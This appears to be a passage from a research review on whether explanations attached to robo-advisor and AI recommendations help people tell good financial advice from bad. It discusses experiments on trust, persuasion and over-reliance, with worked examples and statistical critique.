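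Another 40 people took part with a moderator on a video call. They spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group. Their confidence also fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to put their understanding into words. Explaining the model themselves seems to have exposed some of the gaps in their knowledge, but only when they put in the effort.

Anna only has to judge whether the algorithm's treatment of her makes sense, not predict how it would treat other people, so she might do badly on Chromik and colleagues' test and still judge her own portfolio well. The false confidence is more worrying, because if she feels she has understood the recommendation, she has little reason to keep looking for flaws in it.

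Making explanations simpler may even increase this risk. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. Some statements followed from the explanation, while others were about things it didn't cover. Participants understood feature importance better than counterfactuals, which give the smallest change in the facts that would alter the result. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from feature importance, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits.

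Anna could make the same mistake with a feature-based explanation that doesn't list the flat. She might conclude that the robo-advisor's calculation included the flat but gave it little weight.

### Whether poor explanations are to blame

Defenders of the view can accept these results and blame the explanations people received. Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations of financial recommendations usually follow developers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. They describe focus groups on a house-price estimation tool in which people struggled with the idea of feature importance itself. In *Trust in Transparency*, a qualitative study of AI loan decisions, Sunny (2025) also finds that purely technical transparency is not enough and calls for explanations that supply context. Chromik and colleagues recommend guiding users through an explanation instead of giving them a fixed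 justification, even if doing so reveals the model's complexity.

The experiments give this reply some support. People caught more errors with highlighted routes than with written ones, and Deo's participants understood detailed charts from a transparent model much better than those from a surrogate. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite an experiment on open-ended questions in which some explanations helped people detect errors.

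But if defenders of this view blame every failure on a poor explanation, no result can count against it. They have to say in advance what makes an explanation good. One possible criterion, based on Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, is that a good explanation makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task unaided. Anna's rationale fails by this standard. She can read it in seconds, but the only things she can check in it are two facts, both of which are true.

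A better explanation might read: "A score of 8 is meant for money you will not need for at least eight years. It does not account for large purchases you are planning." Anna could quickly compare both sentences with her own plans. The firm could write them without knowing that her advice was wrong, as long as it knew the assumptions behind its scoring and what the scoring left out.

In Anna's case, though, the firm already knows about the flat, so it could compare her two-year horizon with the assumption behind the score and correct the portfolio before she saw it. This kind of explanation is more useful when the firm lacks the relevant fact, for example if Anna also owed her parents money and the questionnaire never asked about family loans.

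## The view that explanations mainly persuade

An explanation might also make Anna accept her portfolio without helping her check it. She agrees with both facts in the rationale and concludes that the firm has assessed her carefully. People who take this view expect explanations to raise acceptance of both good and bad advice, as explanation A does in the worked example.

### The Robex experiment

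The most direct test is an experiment by Bertrand and colleagues on legally required explanations, for which they built Robex, a simplified life-insurance robo-advisor. *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), a talk on the project, lists ways explanations can go wrong, including automation bias (a tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes), confirmation bias and the illusion of explanatory depth.

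Bertrand and colleagues recruited 256 paid participants through an online panel. Each answered questions about their investment aim, financial knowledge, appetite for risk, existing investments and how much they wanted to invest. Robex then recommended a plan, which was correct for half of the participants and deliberately incorrect for the other half. Each half had four groups of 32. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw a fixed chart, an adjustable chart or a conversational text. The explanations linked the participant's characteristics to the plan. All participants also saw product descriptions and definitions, so even those without an explanation had some information for judging the plan.

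The experiment varied both the explanation and the quality of the advice, so it could measure how well participants told good advice from bad. Participants also judged whether the plan suited their own situation rather than an invented client's.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether participants thought the plan seemed suited to their situation | Explanations did not improve appropriate reliance |
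| Understanding | Questions about the plan's risk level, its share of capital-protected funds and what is special about those funds | No improvement with explanations; people understood incorrect plans less well, but did not necessarily reject them |
| Trust | Ratings of statements such as that Robex acts in the participant's best interest | Higher with conversational explanations, sometimes to participants' detriment |

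The finding about incorrect plans suggests that confusion may not protect clients from bad advice. Participants had more trouble understanding a plan that did not fit them, but many do not seem to have taken this as a reason to reject it. Education also affected both how well they understood an incorrect plan and whether they accepted it.

Groups of 32 can reveal only large effects on acceptance. If half of a group accepts a recommendation, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. It is about 25 points for the difference between two groups, and about 35 points for a change in discrimination, which involves four groups. Explanation B in the worked example raises discrimination from 20 to 50 points, a remarkably large improvement for a few lines of text. If the true improvement were that large, an experiment with groups of 32 would find a statistically significant effect only about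 45% of the time. Combining the three formats helps only to a limited extent, because only 64 people saw no explanation. Robex therefore provides no evidence that explanations improve judgement, but it can't rule out a useful improvement.

The experiment had a better chance of detecting a change in trust than a change in appropriate reliance. A trust score averages several ratings, so it carries more information than a single yes-or-no answer. Researchers can also combine the trust scores of people who saw correct and incorrect plans, which gives 64 people for each format. This could partly explain why Bertrand and colleagues found an effect on trust but not on appropriate reliance. Higher trust also does not necessarily mean higher acceptance, so Robex is better evidence that explanations fail to help than that they persuade.

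Bertrand suggests that people may have trusted the conversational version because the format was familiar or because it made Robex seem more human. If so, a conversational format might have the same effect even if it gave no reasons for the advice.

### Conversation without added reasons

Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, tested the format separately from the reasons given. Private investors answered the same questions about their finances and attitude to risk either on an ordinary form or in a chat window. The chat version added emoticons and acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!", but no further reasons for the recommendation.

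In the first study, 307 participants rated how warm and caring the service seemed, which Hildebrand and Bergner call affective trust. The average was 3.27 out of 7 for the form, 3.90 for a chat without acknowledgements or emoticons, and 4.37 for a chat with them. In the second study, 309 participants received 100,000 virtual coins to invest and a portfolio that matched their risk profile. One participant, chosen at random, would receive 1% of any gain in real money. Chat users invested 62.7% of their coins in the portfolio, compared with 55.7% for form users. Chat users were also more likely to invest everything (19.4%, compared with 7.8% of form users).

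In their third study, Hildebrand and Bergner tested bad advice by giving 154 investors a portfolio opposite to their risk profile. Cautious investors received one heavy in shares, and risk-seeking investors received one designed to preserve capital. Among form users, 40.0% accepted the portfolio, compared with 73.4% of chat users. The gap was about as large for cautious investors (38.0% and 71.2%) as for risk-seeking ones (44.0% and 80.0%).

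None of the investors in this study received a suitable portfolio, so the study could not measure discrimination, the gap between acceptance of good and bad advice. If everyone had accepted every suitable portfolio, the gap would have reached its maximum of 27 points for chat users and 60 for form users. The second study did use suitable portfolios, but it measured how much people invested, not whether they accepted the recommendation, so its 7-point increase is not comparable with the 33-point increase for bad advice.

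A fourth study, with 259 investors, tested advice that was costly instead of mismatched. Participants learned that an ideal portfolio would have 30% in actively managed investments. The robo-advisor then recommended a higher share to beat the market, although this would raise the annual fees. Form users chose 33.0% on average, while chat users chose 44.0%. Other participants saw a prominent warning that such a system might be programmed to act in the firm's interest. With the warning, form users chose 32.5% and chat users 39.7%, but the warning made no statistically significant difference in either group. It gave investors a general reason for suspicion but didn't show them what was wrong with this recommendation.

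Across the studies, people spent an average of 288 seconds with the chat and 162 seconds with the form, but those who used the chat were less likely to question the result.

The effect on trust may depend on taking part in a conversation. Eichler and Schwab (2025), in *Differences in Investment Behavior*, asked 165 people in the United States to evaluate scenarios involving static robo-advisors, conversational robo-advisors and human advisers, and found no significant differences in trust. This result does not contradict Hildebrand and Bergner's, because reading about a chat is a weaker experience than having one, but it suggests that describing a robo-advisor as conversational is not enough to increase trust.

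These studies examine how advice is presented more than the reasons given for it. They are relevant because many explanations are now conversational. When a firm replaces a chart with a friendly paragraph, it changes both the tone and the content, so either could be the cause if people accept more advice.

### Explanations designed to win agreement

*Humans in XAI* (2024) compares several kinds of explanation in a lottery experiment with 742 people. Participants chose how much risk to take, with between €0.10 and €3.85 at stake. An on-screen robot head called Floka then recommended a level of risk based on their answers to 11 questions about their attitude to risk, and they chose again. The table shows how many moved towards the recommendation, excluding those whose first choice already matched it.

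| Explanation | What participants saw | Took the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | Three short arguments based on their answers | 61.5% |
| Emotional | A comment on how their current mood might bias their choice | 60.6% |
| Transparent | All the answers used, with the effect of each | 58.1% |
| Authoritarian | "Another decision is inappropriate!" | 57.9% |
| None | Only that the advice was based on their personality profile | 50.7% |

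Only the guided explanation clearly beat no explanation. The simple comparison fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the gap of about 11 points was significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' first choice, age, gender and other characteristics.

The paper concludes that guided explanations produce more reliance than transparent ones, but the result depends on how reliance is measured. The difference in how many people took the advice, 61.5% against 58.1%, could easily be chance. People's final choices were closer to the recommendation with guided explanations. Among those who rejected the advice, the typical choice was two steps away with a guided explanation and four with a transparent one. Among those who took it, the average distance was 0.88 steps with a guided explanation and 1.24 with a transparent one, though the evidence for this difference is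 weaker (p = 0.095). People who took the advice without any explanation were closer still, at 0.66 steps.

About as many people followed the recommendation when it came with the authoritarian message, which gave no reasons, as when it came with the full list of answers and their effects. If people were using the list to check the recommendation, one might expect them to respond differently to it than to a bare command. But neither group differed significantly from the group without an explanation, so this is only a hint that the content of the reasons mattered little.

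Floka's recommendations were meant to suit each participant, and the researchers treated greater reliance as success. The experiment included no bad recommendations, so it can't show whether three well-chosen arguments would have been just as effective at persuading people to accept the wrong level of risk. A firm could easily use the same technique for an unsuitable portfolio by mentioning the few answers that favour it and leaving out the rest, as Anna's rationale does. An explanation that persuades people to accept good advice without helping them check it will also persuade them to accept bad advice.

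Trust did not rise along with acceptance. Among people who took Floka's advice, those given no explanation reported more trust than those given a guided, emotional or authoritarian one. In Robex, by contrast, conversational explanations raised trust but had no demonstrated effect on appropriate reliance.

Explanations can also make people willing to pay more for advice. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants received free investment advice until the fourteenth and last day, when the researchers asked whether they still wanted it and how much they would pay. Participants given either a global explanation, which covers the model as a whole, or an explanation of the adviser's performance were willing to pay significantly more than those given AI advice without an explanation. The effect of feature-based explanations fell just short of significance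 (p = 0.057). The paper recommends keeping explanations short and simple, which makes sense for a firm that wants customers, but clients gain from paying more only if the advice is worth the price.

### When explanations cost people their correct answers

The experiments with Floka and with paid advice did not include deliberately bad advice, and Hildebrand and Bergner did not vary the reasons. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, varied the explanations and recorded how people responded when the AI was wrong. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they decided on their own first, saw the AI's verdict and then decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time.

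One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including a chart of the most important facts and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict. A third could get the same explanations in a chat by choosing from set questions. A fourth used a version of this chat that steered them back to the three facts they had considered most important, so they could compare their own reasoning with the AI's. The last group typed questions to a chatbot built on a large language model.

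| Explanation | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that returned to participants' own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

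All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to give up a correct answer. The increase in switching to correct advice was smaller, and it was statistically significant only for the chat with set questions. With the dashboard, for example, people switched to correct advice 15 points more often but gave up correct answers 28 points more often. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the AI was usually right, so people gained something by agreeing with it more. All five groups would have scored higher, on average, by accepting every verdict.

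Each person saw only ten applicants, so many had few cases that counted towards the rates of switching and keeping. Those rates are therefore less precise than they look. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up, after registering their plan for the other groups. But the fall from 57% to between 11% and 29% is large and appears in all four groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

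This result conflicts with Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, in which people kept a correct answer about 70% of the time with or without an explanation. The type of explanation may account for some of the difference. The hotel reviews had a few highlighted words, which participants could ignore, while He and colleagues required people to open at least two explanations for each applicant. Lay people may also be more willing to believe that an AI has a superior method for assessing loans than for spotting fake reviews. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

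The Delft participants had enough time, and they spent more of it when they were given explanations: on average, 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard, between 45 and 52 with the two simpler chats and 62 with the language model. If people accept errors because checking takes too much effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, then people who were already putting in the effort should have checked more. But the group that spent the longest kept the fewest correct answers. They may have spent the extra time learning about the AI's reasoning instead of looking again at the applicant.

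That group also did worst on a test of whether the facts they considered important were the ones that had driven the AI's verdict. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Consistent with this, people who felt they understood the AI better also relied on it more when it was wrong. However, people who trust an AI from the start may simply rate everything about it more highly.

### How reasons persuade

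Giving reasons can make an adviser look competent. A person who can't assess a portfolio may still notice that the adviser has considered several facts, uses the right vocabulary and doesn't hesitate. The meta-analysis of advice experiments found that such impressions matter. Relying on them is a reasonable shortcut when only competent advisers can produce good explanations, but it fails when software can produce a fluent explanation for any recommendation.

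A client may also feel less responsible for the outcome. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied this alongside perceived competence in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw feature-based explanations. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (a "negative consultation") and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one (a "positive consultation").

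The study found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that this transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations, as people who think explanations improve judgement would hope. But the transparency also increased participants' trust in the AI's competence and led them to attribute more responsibility to it, both of which were associated with more negative consultations.

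Such effects can hide each other. Suppose people follow wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations. Explanations help them notice some errors, which lowers the figure by 10 points, but also increase their trust and weaken their sense of responsibility, which raises it by 12, to 42%. An experimenter who measured only acceptance would conclude that the explanations had done almost nothing, although they had changed people's behaviour in two opposing ways.

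Matschak and colleagues found that the side effects of transparency made people in their experiment more likely to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They found no comparable pattern for positive consultations, in which the AI's advice leads someone to correct a mistake.

Their account of why showing explanations had an effect is less certain than the effect itself, because they randomly assigned only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility by asking participants. Someone who tends to defer to machines may report high trust, hold the AI responsible and follow its errors, without any of these causing the others. Researchers could test the role of responsibility directly by telling some participants that they alone would be responsible for the result.

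The setting may also have encouraged people to pass on responsibility. Matschak and colleagues are interested in repeated decisions that each carry little personal risk, so people have little reason to check every one. Anna makes a single decision, and she will lose the flat if it goes wrong. This gives her more reason to feel responsible, but also more reason to want someone to share the burden.

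Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. *Humans in XAI* cites Bauer and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people do not always process explanations as intended. In an investment game with lay people and a price-estimation task with property professionals, Bauer and colleagues found that feature-based explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts. Participants were also more willing to learn from an explanation that confirmed what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist or grow. Some carried their new beliefs over to related decisions.

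Suppose Anna already thinks that calm people should own shares. An explanation that lists her attitude to risk first seems to confirm this, and she may apply the rule when she later chooses a pension fund by herself. A study that records only whether she accepted the first portfolio would miss this effect. The effect could be beneficial if the algorithm's weights were sensible, but in this case Anna learns to ignore how soon she will need the money.

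These ways of persuading people call for different remedies. If explanations persuade by making the robo-advisor seem competent, the firm could show clients how often its recommendations turn out to be unsuitable. If clients pass responsibility to the robo-advisor, a reminder that the decision is theirs might help, although the firm remains legally responsible for assessing suitability. Neither remedy would correct a false belief that clients had already formed from an explanation.

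### Bad advice from human advisers

People also have trouble resisting bad advice from other people, which suggests the problem did not begin with algorithms. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. People trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing could look like accusing the adviser of bias. Honest information about an adviser can therefore increase compliance even when it reduces trust. The pressure weakened when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

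Anna should find it easier to refuse a robo-advisor's advice than a human adviser's, because a robo-advisor has no feelings to hurt and she decides in private. The friendly chat in Hildebrand and Bergner's experiments may bring back some social pressure, but the experiments measured warmth and trust, not whether people felt awkward about saying no.

Clients can also misjudge how good an adviser is. Agnew and colleagues (2018) found in *First Impressions Matter* that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad advice. An adviser could exploit this by starting with an easy topic, where the client can recognise the right answer, and relying on the goodwill this creates when the topic gets harder. Anna's rationale is similar in that it presents facts she can confirm before a conclusion she is much less able to assess.

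Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, cast some doubt on how general this is. They found that whether advice agreed with what most people already believe had hardly any effect on participants' beliefs about its quality or on their later demand for advice. But advice still influenced participants' guesses, whatever they believed about its quality. If clients behave the same way, teaching them to identify weak advisers would not be enough, because they might still use advice they had correctly judged to be poor.

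Explaining advice does not seem to help people reject bad advice. In two online experiments, investors chose between two investments in each of 100 rounds and could ask a financial adviser which to pick. When the advice came with an explanation, they followed it whether its quality was high or low. When the advice was both explained and of high quality, they were also more willing to follow it if it recommended taking more risk than if it recommended taking less. Cautious advice may therefore need a stronger explanation than risky advice to have the same influence, which would put clients like Anna, who need cautious advice, at a disadvantage.

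## The view that explanations change little

Explanations might have little effect on how often people accept either good or bad advice. People may do what they would have done anyway, whether or not they read the explanation, because they already know how much risk they want or because seeing the recommended portfolio is enough for them to decide.

Averages from other fields are consistent with this view. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments in which people chose between set options with an AI's help. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly compared with AI advice alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether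 explanations affect investment choices.

### A chart for real clients

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues ran their field trial for 105 days. The French platform randomly selected some clients to see a chart explaining their risk score, while the others saw only the score and the portfolio. Clients who started again saw the same version. In all, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts, 2,291 with the chart and 2,354 without it.

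The chart had one bar for each factor, such as investment horizon. The bars described the typical client with a given score, so everyone who scored 9 saw the same chart. It left out the client's own answers, how far they were from the average, and which answers, if different, would have changed her score.

The bars were also hard to interpret. Their length showed how much each factor counted towards the score, but their labels described the factor itself, such as "short-term" and "long-term" for the horizon. A client could easily take a long bar to mean a long horizon, when it meant that the horizon counted heavily towards the score.

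Clients accepted the recommended profile in 54.63% of contracts without the chart and 55.26% with it (p = 0.666). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.2 points lower with the chart to 3.5 points higher. The true interval is probably a little wider, because this calculation treats every contract as independent and some clients signed more than one. The chart also made no detectable difference to how often clients opened the "Modify" panel, changed their profile or went through the process again.

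The overall rate conceals large differences between scores, but the chart made little difference at any of them.

| Recommended score | Contracts | Accepted without chart | Accepted with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 1,069 | 85% | 84% |
| 7 | 391 | 65% | 65% |
| 8 | 1,120 | 48% | 49% |
| 9 | 1,869 | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 196 | 80% | 84% |

Rejecting bad advice protects a client only if she replaces it with something better. Clients who changed the recommendation usually took more risk, moving up the scale in 1,645 contracts and down in 448. Of those who turned down a score of 8, almost three-quarters chose a 10, which is entirely in shares. If Anna had done the same, a 30% fall in share prices would have cost her €12,000 instead of €8,400.

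### Phones, computers and returning users

The client's device predicted acceptance much better than the chart did. Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting than computer users with similar finances and the same recommended score. If half of a group of computer users accepted, about 58% of comparable phone users would. First-time users had about 39% higher odds of accepting than returning users.

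Neither difference shows cause and effect, because clients chose their own devices and decided whether to come back. Someone who sits down at a computer to invest may already intend to compare portfolios. Still, some evidence suggests that the device itself matters. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Mograbi, who assigned devices at random and found smartphone users less willing to pay for useful information. Phone users on the French platform also opened the "Modify" panel less often. First-time users opened it more often than returning users, so first-time users' higher acceptance does not seem to come from a failure to look.

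One result offers weak evidence that the chart made some people more cautious. Among computer users who chose a safer portfolio than the recommended one, those who had seen the chart moved about 0.4 steps further down the scale. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for experience with the platform. The comparison also included only people who had already decided to take less risk, and the chart could have influenced who was in that group.

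### Two pension portfolios written by AI

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. All the employees had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. A computer simulated how each portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and participants received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (at most about €20) depending on the result.

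Participants first chose a portfolio on their own. They then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had produced the recommendations from the same table of products. The aggressive recommendation put 60% of the money in high-risk products and the conservative one 20%. Half of the participants also read a short rationale.

Choi and colleagues measured "pass-through", the share of the difference between the two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. For example, the recommended percentages in high-risk products differed by 40 points, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by 13.7 points, so pass-through on this measure was 34%.

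To cover all 11 products at once, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = sum of [(A − C) × (P − C)] ÷ sum of [(A − C)²]

For each product, A is its percentage in the aggressive recommendation, C its percentage in the conservative one and P its percentage in the participant's portfolio. The conservative recommendation has a position of 0, the aggressive one 1, and an equal mix of the two 0.5. Pass-through is the average final position of people who saw the aggressive recommendation minus that of people who saw the conservative one, adjusted for their starting positions. Participants were randomly assigned to a recommendation, so the difference measures the effect of the advice.

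| | Pass-through | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 37% | 30% to 43% |
| Without a rationale | 32% | 23% to 41% |
| With a rationale | 41% | 32% to 50% |
| Difference made by the rationale | 9 points | −4 to 22 points |

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, those who revised moved about halfway to it. The rationale had no statistically significant effect on pass-through, meaning how far participants moved towards the recommendation (p = 0.179).

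This is much weaker evidence of no effect than the French result, because the interval includes an increase of 22 points, which would raise pass-through by about two-thirds. Among people who revised after seeing the conservative portfolio, those who had read the rationale reduced their expected return by about half a percentage point more than the others. That hints at an effect, although the researchers tested many outcomes, so it could be chance. The experiment doesn't rule out that the rationale persuades people moderately well.

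The rationales gave participants little information for judging the advice. Both described the portfolio as a balance between returns and stability, although one portfolio held three times as much in high-risk products as the other. The aggressive portfolio's rationale gave high volatility or poor returns as the reason for leaving out four products, but it didn't mention that Product 11, which received 30% of the money, was more volatile than three of them. Neither rationale referred to anything about the participant, so nobody could compare the reasons with their own circumstances.

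### Explanations people have to ask for

The French platform and the Korean researchers put the explanation on the screen, whereas Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, studied what happens when people can choose whether to see one. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, the experiment at Queen's University in Canada had 363 business students play hosts on an invented rental site. After learning that similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170, the students set a price. A human or AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower one, and the students could ask for an explanation before deciding.

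Students were less likely to accept a recommendation to lower their price than one to raise it, although both would have increased their expected revenue. They were less reluctant to lower it when the adviser was an AI. Only half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than the human adviser. Many who asked kept their original price. Jenkin and colleagues conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

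This conclusion is less secure than the other two because the students chose whether to see an explanation. Suppose half of them are doubters, who would accept 30% of recommendations without an explanation, and the rest would accept 70%. If only the doubters ask for an explanation, and it raises their acceptance to 45%, people who saw an explanation will still accept less often than people who didn't. The comparison would make a persuasive explanation seem to have no effect on acceptance or even to lower it. The experiment also included no bad advice, so it could not show whether explanations helped anyone reject it.

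### Why reasons might make no difference

Clients may have made up their minds before they see the explanation, in which case it would have little effect. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect this of the many people who moved to an all-share portfolio whatever the robo-advisor had recommended. In the Korean experiment, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. However, the researchers asked about this belief after the decision, so some people may have been justifying their choice.

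Fixed preferences can't be the whole explanation, because most of the Korean participants did change their portfolios. They may have responded to the percentages and found that the rationale added nothing. Their screen already showed each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility, with their own portfolio and the AI's side by side, so a sentence saying that Product 1 is stable only repeated the table. The French chart had a similar weakness, since a client who sees that 80% of her money will go into shares hardly needs a chart to know that such portfolios are for people comfortable with risk. An explanation that only restates the recommendation should have little effect, but one that reveals an assumption behind the score could still matter.

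People may also not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), paid online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. One of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

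The hidden instruction makes the problem look worse than it is, because everyone who encountered it had already chosen the same answer as the AI and had little reason to read on. Participants generally took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise (intervals of 2.0 to 21.7 and 1.2 to 20.7). Anna would probably skim the reasons for an 8 if she already had a portfolio heavy in shares in mind, but she might read them closely if she expected something cautious.

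Some people choose not to see explanations of an AI's advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided on real loans of $10,000 with help from an AI that penalised borrowers who were women or not white. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations that would have revealed the penalty. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Investors don't have the same moral reason to avoid explanations, but they too may underestimate how much they could learn from them.

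### What unchanged behaviour can hide

Neither the French trial nor the Korean experiment classified any advice as bad, so neither could measure whether explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. An unchanged acceptance rate might mean that the explanation did nothing, or that it raised acceptance of good advice and lowered acceptance of bad advice. For example, if 80% of recommendations are good, a rise of 2.5 points in acceptance of those and a fall of 10 points for the rest would leave the overall rate unchanged, while acceptance of good advice would rise by 12.5 points relative to bad advice.

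When bad advice is rare, an explanation could help many people reject it without detectably changing overall acceptance, even if it had no effect on how often they accept good advice. Suppose that one French recommendation in 20 was unsuitable, and that the chart cut acceptance of those recommendations from 55% to 15%. Overall acceptance would fall by only 2 points, which is within the trial's confidence interval. Nothing in the trial suggests that the chart protected clients this way, and a chart of averages seems unlikely to have such a large effect, but the result cannot rule it out.

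The trial is much better evidence against general persuasion. If the chart had raised acceptance of both good and bad advice by 15 points, as explanation A does in the worked example, overall acceptance would also have risen by 15 points, far above the upper limit of 3.5. The chart did not strongly increase acceptance, at least among people who signed. A friendly chat or a rationale that includes only the favourable facts might do so.

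The restriction to people who signed matters because the platform did not let the researchers disclose how many clients had started the process. Suppose that 500 people would sign without the chart, and 275 of them (55%) would accept the recommendation. With the chart, 40 of the 500 see that the service has misjudged them and leave before signing. If 22 of those 40 would otherwise have accepted, 253 of the remaining 460 accept, which is still 55%. The data would omit the 40 people who rejected the advice most decisively, by leaving.

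The number of contracts gives a rough check on this. Clients signed 2,291 contracts with the chart and 2,354 without it. If the platform assigned equal numbers of clients to each version, these counts are consistent with the chart reducing signatures by up to about 8% or increasing them by up to about 3%. A mass departure is therefore unlikely. But the effect that matters for Anna is a few clients leaving because the advice was unsuitable, and the trial would not have detected that.

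In the Korean experiment, the same portfolio could be good advice for one participant and bad for another. A 36-year-old had 24 years for the simulated investments to recover from a fall, while a 55-year-old had five. If the rationale led younger people to follow the aggressive portfolio more closely and older people to follow it less, the average could stay the same. Which portfolio offered more return for its risk also depended on how the products' returns moved together. The conservative one offered slightly more if the returns were unrelated, but the aggressive one offered more if they tended to rise and fall together even moderately.

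Robex did include plans its designers knew were incorrect, but its groups were too small to detect a moderate change. Larger experiments outside investing have found that explanations affect how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations in ordinary language made participants more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy also improved, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

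Spillner and colleagues found a similar pattern among people with no experience of AI. With text explanations, these participants switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Few people have firm opinions about the price of a stranger's car or a student's chances of graduating, but many of the French investors seem to have known which portfolio they wanted. This may be why explanations influenced people more than the chart influenced the investors.

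## The view that higher acceptance is the right goal

An explanation that persuades clients without improving their judgement might still leave most of them better off. Many households invest badly on their own. If a robo-advisor's recommendations are usually better than the choices clients would make themselves, anything that raises acceptance helps the average client. People who take this view worry less about the few clients who accept bad advice than about the many who turn down good advice. Whether they are right depends on how much good advice helps, how much bad advice harms and how common bad advice is.

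### How much robo-advice helps

Lambrecht and colleagues measured the benefit of automated advice in a ten-week experiment with 742 people in the UK. Each week, participants divided £50 of experimental money among up to four invented assets, and 100 randomly chosen participants received the final value of their portfolios. One group invested alone. A second saw a robo-advisor's recommended portfolio, matched to the risk attitude each person had shown in an earlier choice between lotteries. In a third, the recommended portfolio took effect automatically unless the participant changed it. The researchers told participants only that they had calibrated the algorithm to each person's preferences, so the advice came with almost no explanation.

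One asset was a trap. It gained 20% in two of three equally likely outcomes and lost 64% in the third, but a mix of the other three assets did better in every outcome. One participant emailed the researchers to say that this asset was clearly the best and the robo-advisor was wrong to avoid it.

To compare people with different attitudes to risk, the researchers used certainty equivalents. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that an investor would value as highly as the portfolio itself. They calculated it for each pound invested in each week, and then:

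loss = £50 × (product of the ten weekly values for the best portfolios − product of the ten weekly values for the chosen portfolios)

| | Investing alone | Advice only | Advice by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Share of money in the trap asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Portfolios adjusted in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| People holding only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

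Advice almost halved the loss, and making it the default cut the loss by about three-quarters. But the robo-advisor's portfolios were the best available by design, so the experiment measures what people gain from perfect advice and not what they lose by accepting bad advice. The default worked partly because people left it alone, and only 56% of that group visited the platform in the last week. A default would be just as effective at putting people into unsuitable portfolios.

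*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) followed more than 55,000 customers of Vanguard, a US fund company, who had managed their own investments before joining its robo-advisor between 2015 and 2017. The share of their money in index funds, which track a market instead of trying to beat it, rose from 46% to 81%. International funds rose from 11% to 31%, and cash fell from 19% to 2%. Average fund fees fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but the service itself charges up to 0.30%, so some customers may have paid more in total.

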